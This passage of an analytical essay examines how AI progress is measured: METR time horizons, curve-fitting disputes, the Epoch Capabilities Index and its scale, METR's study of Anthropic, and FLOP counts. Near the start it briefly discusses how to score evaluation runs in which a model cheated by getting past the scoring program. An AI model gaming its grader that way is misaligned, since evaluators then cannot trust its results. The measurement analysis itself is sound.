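One decision about scoring can have such a large effect because success on the fitted curve falls slowly with task length. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings. If β is 0.41, as for Opus 4.5, raising the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 87% would produce the same shift, so a moderate change in the number of passes moves the 50% point a long way. The longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours was also an extrapolation to tasks nine times as long as any the model had attempted.

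Neither figure is clearly right. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so counting its run as a success measures its skill at getting past the scoring program. But the model might have completed some tasks if cheating had been impossible, so counting every cheating run as a failure may understate its ability.

### Exponential or sigmoid

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to METR's choice of curve. It fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped logistic curve, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon grows by the most minutes per month, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid and had placed the inflection point far in the future.

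Data from before the bend hardly distinguish the two shapes, so the result can depend on how the fit weights errors. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizons, while METR fitted its line by minimizing the squared error in their logarithms. If a curve gives 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 176 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160, the errors in minutes are 4 and 16. Once squared, the second error counts 16 times as much as the first. Measured in doublings, the errors are 1 and 0.14, and once squared, the first counts more than 50 times as much as the second.

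A fit in raw minutes or hours therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons for three of them as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 110 for xAI's Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. These models came out within four months of each other in 2025, and over such a short period an exponential and the middle of a sigmoid both look almost straight.

Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid because it has an extra parameter and was fitted to minimize squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that curves fitted in different ways aren't directly comparable.

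Fitting the logarithms of the horizons seems better for this data, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 61 hours wide, while for a model with a four-minute horizon, an error of one hour would be 15 times the horizon itself. Minimizing squared error in hours therefore gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which METR knows least precisely.

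Later models give a more direct test of the fitted sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit puts at 6 June 2025. That date falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, so the curve should have been at roughly 100 minutes then, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes). Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was already above that ceiling before the paper appeared in February 2026. The whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was also above it. A working week is about 12 times as long as the ceiling.

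The single sigmoid therefore stopped fitting the frontier almost immediately. Ge and colleagues had offered it to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They didn't present it as a rigorous forecast, and they accepted that exponential growth might continue.

### A product of two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components, which fares better:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

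Here h is the horizon of a model released on date d. The function b(d) is the ability of the base model, the network before it learns to reason at length, and r(d) is the quality of its reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, and r is zero for models that don't reason before answering. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes. The components multiply because, in this account, reasoning greatly improves a good base model but is useless without one.

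In one fitted model, the estimated inflection point is November 2024 for the base component and June 2026 for the reasoning component. On this view, base models improved exponentially and then began to level off just as reasoning took over, which kept the combined trend looking exponential.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler case, the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. This product grows exponentially before the first inflection, slows as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last. On a logarithmic scale the components' growth rates add up, so two components that each double every year give fourfold growth at first, twofold growth once one has levelled off, and none once both have.

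In this simple case growth can only slow down, but METR estimates faster growth since 2024 than since 2019. The full formula can reproduce a temporary acceleration because the factor 1 + γ₂r stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to grow rapidly.

The model predicts that the doubling time should have been getting noticeably longer by the autumn of 2026. A sigmoid's percentage growth rate has halved by the time it reaches its inflection point, and the base component should have been contributing very little by June. Faisal's account of the November update gives no sign of this slowdown, although only a handful of models had come out since June.

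Ge and colleagues allow that new breakthroughs could keep growth exponential. This is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, because adding a component for every breakthrough would let it fit almost any past trend. The model also can't forecast the next few years without an estimate of when the next breakthrough will arrive.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Both sides in that dispute take the horizons as given. Nguyen and Fithian ask whether a tenfold increase in the horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling in task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function f(log₂ t), which can rise steeply or stay level but can't fall, and fitted a single function to the results of 26 AIs on all 228 tasks.

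The function is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for these AIs than one that takes 3. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

The flat stretch also makes some horizons unstable. When difficulty barely changes with task length, a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon from one end of the stretch to the other. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

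To check that the flexible function wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared two versions of their model with a variant of METR's formula that gives every AI the same β, since this variant had predicted better than the original. Both versions of their model had lower average errors than the variant on all 12 measures the researchers tried. Much of the improvement came from the AIs in the affected range, so the case for the new method is weaker for the latest models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

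They also found that repeating a run adds less information than it seems to. If runs were independent, an AI would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. An AI that passes a task once will probably pass it again, so even many runs on a few long tasks don't give a precise horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their estimates of each AI's ability (α) without converting them to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than it measures the length of task an AI can do.

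Exponential growth in the horizon is less dramatic than it sounds, because in METR's formula it is the same as linear growth in α. With a β of 0.41 and a horizon that doubles every four months, the odds of success on any given task rise by half every four months. Over a year, the same trend would multiply the horizon by eight and raise the best model's success rate on a task it now completes 20% of the time to about 46%.

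The function may not stay nearly straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again there, a small gain in ability will raise horizons sharply, and if difficulty rises steeply, horizons will seem to stall. A new task suite can therefore change the measured doubling time even if the models improve as before.

### Real work inside AI companies

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR's sample of human testers was small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

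In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that AI companies have published about their own research. On real tasks at Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time when the work would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam finds that 80% horizons estimated from general capability scores are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

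Part of the gap comes from who is timed. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam accepts an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gaps by ten would reduce them to about three- to fourfold. Even the full gaps are only about five doublings, which is less than two years of growth at a doubling every four months. Naam recognizes that exponential growth would soon close a gap of that size, so he also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, at least at 80% success.

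OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula needs only two points, so each month's two success rates are enough to calculate an approximate horizon if we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

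| Horizon calculated from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. These estimates rest on only two data points per month, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data, but the October 80% figure agrees with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes. On these numbers, Naam is right about reliable completion of real tasks, and METR's exponential is roughly right about completing them half the time.

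METR's own suite has produced the same pattern. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 137 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. Some of this difference may be noise in β, because the two horizons would always rise by the same factor if all models shared one β, as in the variant that Nguyen and Fithian used for comparison. Still, a company that wants to leave AI unsupervised needs a success rate well above 80%, and METR's headline figure, the 50% horizon, is little help in predicting when AI will reach that rate.

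The type of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single time horizon averages over these differences.

METR's November results on less tidy tasks support Naam's claim about the level of ability. In one exercise, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

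Each of these tests gives results for only one moment, so they can't show whether ability on such work is growing more slowly. OpenAI's figures do cover several months, and are evidence against Witkin's broader conclusion. If we could learn almost nothing about useful work from METR's benchmark, we would have little reason to expect success on real research tasks of several hours to double in the same year.

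### What happens if compute growth slows

The simplest way to allow for a change in what drives progress is to tie the horizon to training compute, C:

horizon = constant × C^b

If compute grows exponentially, so does the horizon, and b is the horizon's growth rate divided by compute's, both on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows 4.17-fold a year, which is 2.06 doublings. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.33 times a year, so b is 3.33/2.06, or about 1.6.

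If training runs stop getting longer and growth in compute falls to 2.7-fold a year, as in the account of Moore's Law above, compute would double 1.43 times a year and the horizon would double every 5.2 months. Going from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, so it would take 29 months instead of 20.

This strict version assumes that better training methods also depend on compute, for example because researchers need it for their experiments. If methods improve independently of compute, a slowdown in compute growth matters less. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms give a threefold gain each year. At that rate, the slowdown would reduce growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) from 12.5-fold to 8.1-fold a year, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen only from 3.6 to 4.3 months.

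The historical data can't easily separate these versions, because compute and algorithmic efficiency have risen together. But recent growth is hard to reconcile with the strict version. Horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, and a constant b would require compute growth to have sped up by a similar factor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found the company's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that METR was confident faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. The growth rate of compute alone therefore doesn't explain past growth in the horizon, though compute may well limit future growth.

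### One technique or a succession

All the models on METR's chart are language models, but developers have changed how they build them. OpenAI recently published log-perplexity figures, which measure how badly a base model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. They capture the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary by thezvi, points out that pretraining improved very little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Over the same period METR's horizons rose from minutes to hours, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning.

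So the straight line on METR's chart is at least partly an envelope of successive techniques. This agrees with the account that Ge and colleagues give of the years up to 2025. It agrees less well with their sigmoid for base models, because pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's figures show a large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A component that seemed to be near its ceiling turned out to have room to grow. (Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the test.)

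Like any envelope, the chart can't show how much further a single method such as reasoning will go. It also doesn't extend to the other techniques in this comparison. Stockfish can't attempt a software task, so it has no time horizon. A separate chess scale based on how long people need to find a good move couldn't rate some of Stockfish's moves, because no person would find them in any amount of time. The Tiny Recursive Model solves puzzles that take people minutes, but its success on them doesn't show whether it can do other work of the same length.

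Task length may not be a good measure of difficulty, even for language models, when the type of task changes. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on questions about videos, where the time people needed poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. Another group found the same on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An hour of programming and an hour of watching video differ in difficulty for the same model, so a horizon in hours is not a universal unit.

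## Scores that combine many tests

A time horizon comes from one suite of tasks, mostly in software. Developers also report results on dozens of other tests in mathematics, science, vision and general knowledge, but most of these soon become too easy for new models. A capability index combines the results into one score per model, so we can compare models that have no tests in common.

The best-known combined score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The index now draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

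### How the index places models on one line

The index assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope is how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21, it needs only 13. A steep test separates models of similar ability well, but we learn little from it about models far above or below its difficulty.

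Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. The estimate doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Ho and colleagues had just 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works only because many models were scored on several of the same tests.

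An invented example with two tests and three models shows how the overlap helps. Suppose the easy test has a slope of 0.1 and the hard test 0.2. Model A takes only the easy test, model B takes both, and model C takes only the hard one. Rearranging the formula gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D), where s is the score.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 130 |
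| B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 160 |

On the easy test, the left side of the equation is 0 for A and 2 for B. Dividing the difference by the slope puts B 2/0.1 = 20 points above A. On the hard test, the left side is −1 for B and 1 for C, so C is 2/0.2 = 10 points above B. C is therefore 30 points above A, although A and C have no test in common. If we set A at 130, the easy test has a difficulty of 130 and the hard test 155. The formula then predicts the missing scores, which are 95% for C on the easy test and less than 1% for A on the hard one.

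The example takes the slopes as known because four scores aren't enough to estimate them too. The real index is also affected by noise, so Epoch AI gives a range for each model and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

### How fast the index has risen

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the index's original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

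A single straight line doesn't fit the whole period well. Ho and colleagues allowed one change of slope and found it in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 points to 16. Later estimates of the pace since April 2024 are close to 15 points a year.

On its own, this break is weak evidence that progress sped up. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The break in the real data was a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of two.

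Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it evaluates each curve by how well it predicts later models. Epoch AI tried eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML. The first three showed clear acceleration. The best fit used separate lines for models that reason before answering and models that don't, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

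Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

Another explanation is that the tests changed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many new tests appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are strongest in these subjects, so adding the tests may have tilted the index in their favour. The newer tests also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, which is consistent with such a tilt. METR's suite similarly changes from very short tasks to longer ones close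 to where its trend bends. If the essay is right, the index and the time horizon share a flaw, so they don't confirm each other.

The essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive, and WeirdML doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict no break there.

### Why "twice as capable" has no meaning on the index

The kind of scale determines whether one value can be called twice another. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as temperature in kelvin or length in metres, has a true zero, so 20 metres is twice as long as 10 metres.

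The index has no true zero. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore had to choose the zero and the size of a point, and its *FAQ* warns that a single value is meaningless by itself.

On the old scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 66% higher. On the new scale, GPT-4 scores about 125 and GPT-5 scores 150, which is 20% higher. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. The ratio between two gaps in score, however, is the same on both scales. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 0.21 compared with 0.84 on the old scale and 5 points compared with 20 on the new one.

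So the index looks like an interval scale, and Epoch AI treats it as one. According to the FAQ, going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Those equal steps come from the formula, which counts a rise from 50% to 73% on any test as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95% on the same test. Other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models somewhat differently. If each test could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

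Another reasonable curve would probably give much the same broad picture, since the models' index values and their plain ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 in the forum essay. The harder problem is that even a perfect scale for answering test questions needn't be linear in whatever the questions are supposed to measure.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same models

METR's time horizon shows how much the choice of scale matters. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that

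horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

on the original scale, with the horizon in minutes. The fit was good but not exact (R² was 0.85). For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, compared with METR's 137 minutes. The formula implies one doubling of the horizon for every 4.5 points on today's scale, close to Epoch AI's own rule of thumb of 5 points.

If the index rises by 15 points a year and the horizon doubles with every 5 points, the horizon doubles three times a year.

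| Year | Index | Horizon (starting level = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 |
| 1 | 145 | 8 |
| 2 | 160 | 64 |
| 3 | 175 | 512 |

The index rises in a straight line and the horizon rises exponentially, but they describe the same progress and rank the models identically. The third year adds as much as the first on the index, but 64 times as much on the horizon (448 units compared with 7). More test results couldn't show which column measures progress correctly, because each is an exact function of the other.

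The exponential version has odd consequences if we take it literally as a measure of capability. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. Measured in hours, that one upgrade added more than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. The forum essay suggests this happens because the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside programmers on tasks from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable. On this account, the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of ability, and AI progress looks much closer to linear.

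The essay also gives the best counterargument, which is that employers pay for labour by the hour. Hours may therefore be the natural unit, and the exponential the relevant curve, for estimating how much paid work an AI system could take over. The choice of unit, and so whether AI progress counts as exponential, depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Which comparisons survive

A change of scale doesn't affect the order of the models as long as higher scores stay higher. Some comparisons of pace also stay the same, such as the ratio of the paces just before and just after a sudden break in the trend. If f is a smooth, increasing change of scale and I is the index, the pace on the new scale is f′(I) × dI/dt, where f′(I) is the slope of f at I. The index is the same just before and just after the break, so f′(I) cancels when we divide one pace by the other. If the index's growth suddenly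 rises from 15 points a year to 30, the horizon also starts growing twice as fast at that moment, and its doubling time falls from four months to two.

Gradual acceleration is much less robust, because any smooth upward curve becomes a straight line on a suitably chosen scale. The curve shows real acceleration only if we have some reason to trust the original scale. A sudden break doesn't depend on the scale in this way, but a change in the tests can also cause one, and with only a few noisy data points it is hard to tell a break from a gentle curve.

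### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important comparison of pace so far is METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR ran the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. The AECI includes the company's internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

METR, as quoted by thezvi, estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its slightly more cautious overall judgement, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

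Such estimates can depend heavily on where the break goes. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives figures that Anthropic calculated in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview was its newest model. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four, but only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview.

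METR had more data, including three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's documentation for the model Haiku 5.5 gives its own estimate without them as 1.7, so the released models alone show less of the acceleration.

It would be a mistake to convert the 1.9-fold increase into a forecast of time horizons. If the earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year, the new rate would be about 29. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon would then double every two months, much faster than the 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. Both results may be right, since a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's, and METR's estimate may cover different models.

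METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though compute may account for much of Anthropic's progress if it has kept growing at its usual pace. METR attributes most of the extra speed to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with great uncertainty. METR put little weight on informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

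Outsiders can't check most of this, so they have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, as METR acknowledged. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though they let it use their models for free.

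METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, also gives three reasons why METR might be overestimating the acceleration. Factors other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's research progress than METR allowed for, the AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the baseline too low and inflate the ratio. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. However, the acceleration may have kept increasing during the study, in which case an average since October 2025 would understate the current pace.

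### One score or a profile

A single score also hides differences between models with similar totals. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A related analysis of similar data found that two numbers explain most of the variation in test scores. One is close to the index, and the other, called "Claudiness" in the analysis, is high for models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

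The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic and social policy, keeps such differences visible in its AI Capability Indicators by rating AI from 1 to 5 in each of nine domains, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and robotics. Expert groups define the levels in words. For language, level 1 is matching keywords and level 5 includes learning any language from a small amount of data. The experts put the best language models at about level 3 for language, but ChatGPT-4o at only level 2 for social interaction. That model is now old, so the ratings illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

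The levels are ordinal. Nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, so an average across the nine domains would mean very little. The indicators are less useful than the ECI for measuring pace, both for this reason and because a model could improve a great deal without reaching the next level.

Even one domain can combine very different abilities. The OECD gives Sony's robot dog AIBO level 2 for social interaction, the same as ChatGPT-4o. AIBO has a body and some sense of identity, while ChatGPT is better at remembering past interactions and solving social problems. In problem solving, language models reach level 3 for handling problems described in everyday words but are closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve reliably. Older planning programs are at level 2, and they outperform people in well-defined fields such as logistics.

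### Systems that do one thing

Stockfish has no score on the ECI. Epoch AI leaves out tests with Elo ratings because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Chess could easily be scored that way, as the share of points won against a fixed opponent. But Stockfish would still have a result on only one test, so its estimated capability would depend entirely on that test.

The Tiny Recursive Model shows how badly a combined score can fail. It gets 40% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to an index value of about 143, given the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI lists for those puzzles. That would place the network well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and not far below GPT-5. But it can't write code, so it would get zero on WeirdML. Epoch AI's method treats zero as 0.1%, which corresponds to an index value of about 59. No single value fits both results. The network would be left out of the index anyway,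 because the rules require four scores between 10% and 90%.

The index works for language models because they learn from similar text in similar ways, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. IQ tests rely on a similar pattern among people, and an IQ score wouldn't mean much for a bat. If the data included chess programs and puzzle networks, the pattern would largely disappear, and a system's score would depend mostly on which tests Epoch AI had chosen.

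A profile can include specialists if it leaves blanks where a test doesn't apply. Stockfish could have its Elo rating in one row and nothing in the rest. The rating is a good measure within chess because playing well is almost the same as winning, although that connection is weakening. The best programs make so few serious mistakes that they would nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so tournaments begin from positions that favour one side. The results then depend partly on how well a program handles positions that neither player would have allowed in an ordinary game.

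## Compute as a common unit for different techniques

A chess program and a language model may have no test in common, but both perform calculations. If one unit suited both, we could at least compare how much calculation each needs. The usual candidate, the floating-point operation (FLOP), works fairly well for neural networks of similar design, but less well the more the techniques differ.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

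Researchers count training compute in two ways. The first uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For each token of text, running the model takes two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure.

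The second way starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed they reach. Developers rarely publish that fraction. If a researcher assumes 30% when the true figure is 45%, the estimate is a third too low. Counting from the model avoids this problem but doesn't show how much of the hardware's capacity went unused.

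Neither method accounts for the precision of the numbers. According to its specifications, Nvidia's B200 chip does about four times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each operation adds the same amount to the FLOP count at either precision.

Sparsity makes it unclear which operations to count. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts that uses only some of them for each token. It keeps about 30 billion parameters in memory but uses only about 3 billion per token, so each token takes roughly 6 billion FLOP instead of the 60 billion it would take if the model used every parameter.

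Moving data to and from memory takes time and energy but no FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, which reorganizes part of a language model's calculation to save time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

Counting inference as well as training can change which of two models looks more efficient. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compares Qwen3-30B-A3B with the older Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and does better on tests, but it costs more to use because its long reasoning produces many more tokens. Which model is more efficient overall depends on how many questions people ask.

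Some techniques use almost no floating-point operations (FLOP). A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. It repeatedly fixes one value and works out the consequences, which takes comparisons and memory lookups. Older versions of the chess engine Stockfish searched positions using mostly whole numbers, and a spiking chip adds a stored weight to a neuron's total whenever a spike arrives.

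An analogue chip doesn't have separate steps to count. The current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so one wire can do hundreds of multiplications and additions at once. Engineers can state how many FLOP a digital chip would need for the same job, but that number depends on the precision they assume, because the analogue answer contains noise.

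### Converting unlike operations

Gurses, whose capability index adds efficiency to the Kardashev scale, gives a rule for converting these steps into one unit, the operation. An operation sets one two-valued property of matter, such as a bit, to a specified value, regardless of its previous value. If the number of gate switches is undocumented, each bit of the result counts as one operation.

| Step | Operations counted |
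|---|---|
| One switch of a logic gate | 1 |
| One synaptic event (a spike arriving at a connection) | 1 |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 16 |
| One 64-bit FLOP or 64-bit instruction | 64 |
| Adding two ten-digit decimal numbers | 33 |
| One SHA-256d hash, the basic step in bitcoin mining | 256 |

The rule adjusts for precision by counting a 4-bit FLOP as 4 and a 16-bit FLOP as 16, which removes the B200's fourfold advantage with 4-bit numbers. It also gives Stockfish a score, since whole-number instructions count the same way as FLOP.

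But counting bits of results leaves out the work done inside each step. Gurses finds that each counted operation on the supercomputer El Capitan uses as much energy as about 400 switches of a logic gate. A 64-bit FLOP therefore counts as 64 operations but uses the energy of about 26,000 switches. For this reason, Gurses calls the count a lower bound.

The size of the error differs between techniques, so comparisons between them are unreliable. When a spike reaches a neuron on a spiking chip, the chip adds one weight to a total, and the rule counts one operation. A GPU handles the same connection with a 16-bit multiplication and a 16-bit addition, which the rule counts as 32 operations.

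Analogue chips score even lower. Suppose a wire sums 256 products and the chip reads the total as an 8-bit number. Under the default rule, this counts as 8 operations, while the same 256 multiplications and additions on a digital chip using 16-bit numbers count as 8,192 operations.

Gurses also keeps processing, storage and transfer in separate classes, because operations in different classes aren't interchangeable. Memory traffic therefore adds to the energy but not to the processing count. The index measures capacity, the number of operations a given power could support, so it doesn't account for idle hardware or whether the operations were worth doing.

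### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

We can avoid most of these conversions by fixing a task and asking how much less compute a newer method needs for it. If an old method needs C_old to reach a certain performance and a new one needs C_new, the gain in algorithmic efficiency is

G = C_old / C_new

Effective compute is the amount the old method would have needed to match the new one:

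E = G × C

where C is the compute the new method actually uses. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute, so that G is 4, a run of 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasters usually assume that G grows by a constant factor each year and multiply it by the growth in actual compute.

Because G is a ratio, errors in the unit cancel if both methods do the same kind of calculation, but not if the new method uses 4-bit numbers or moves work from training to inference.

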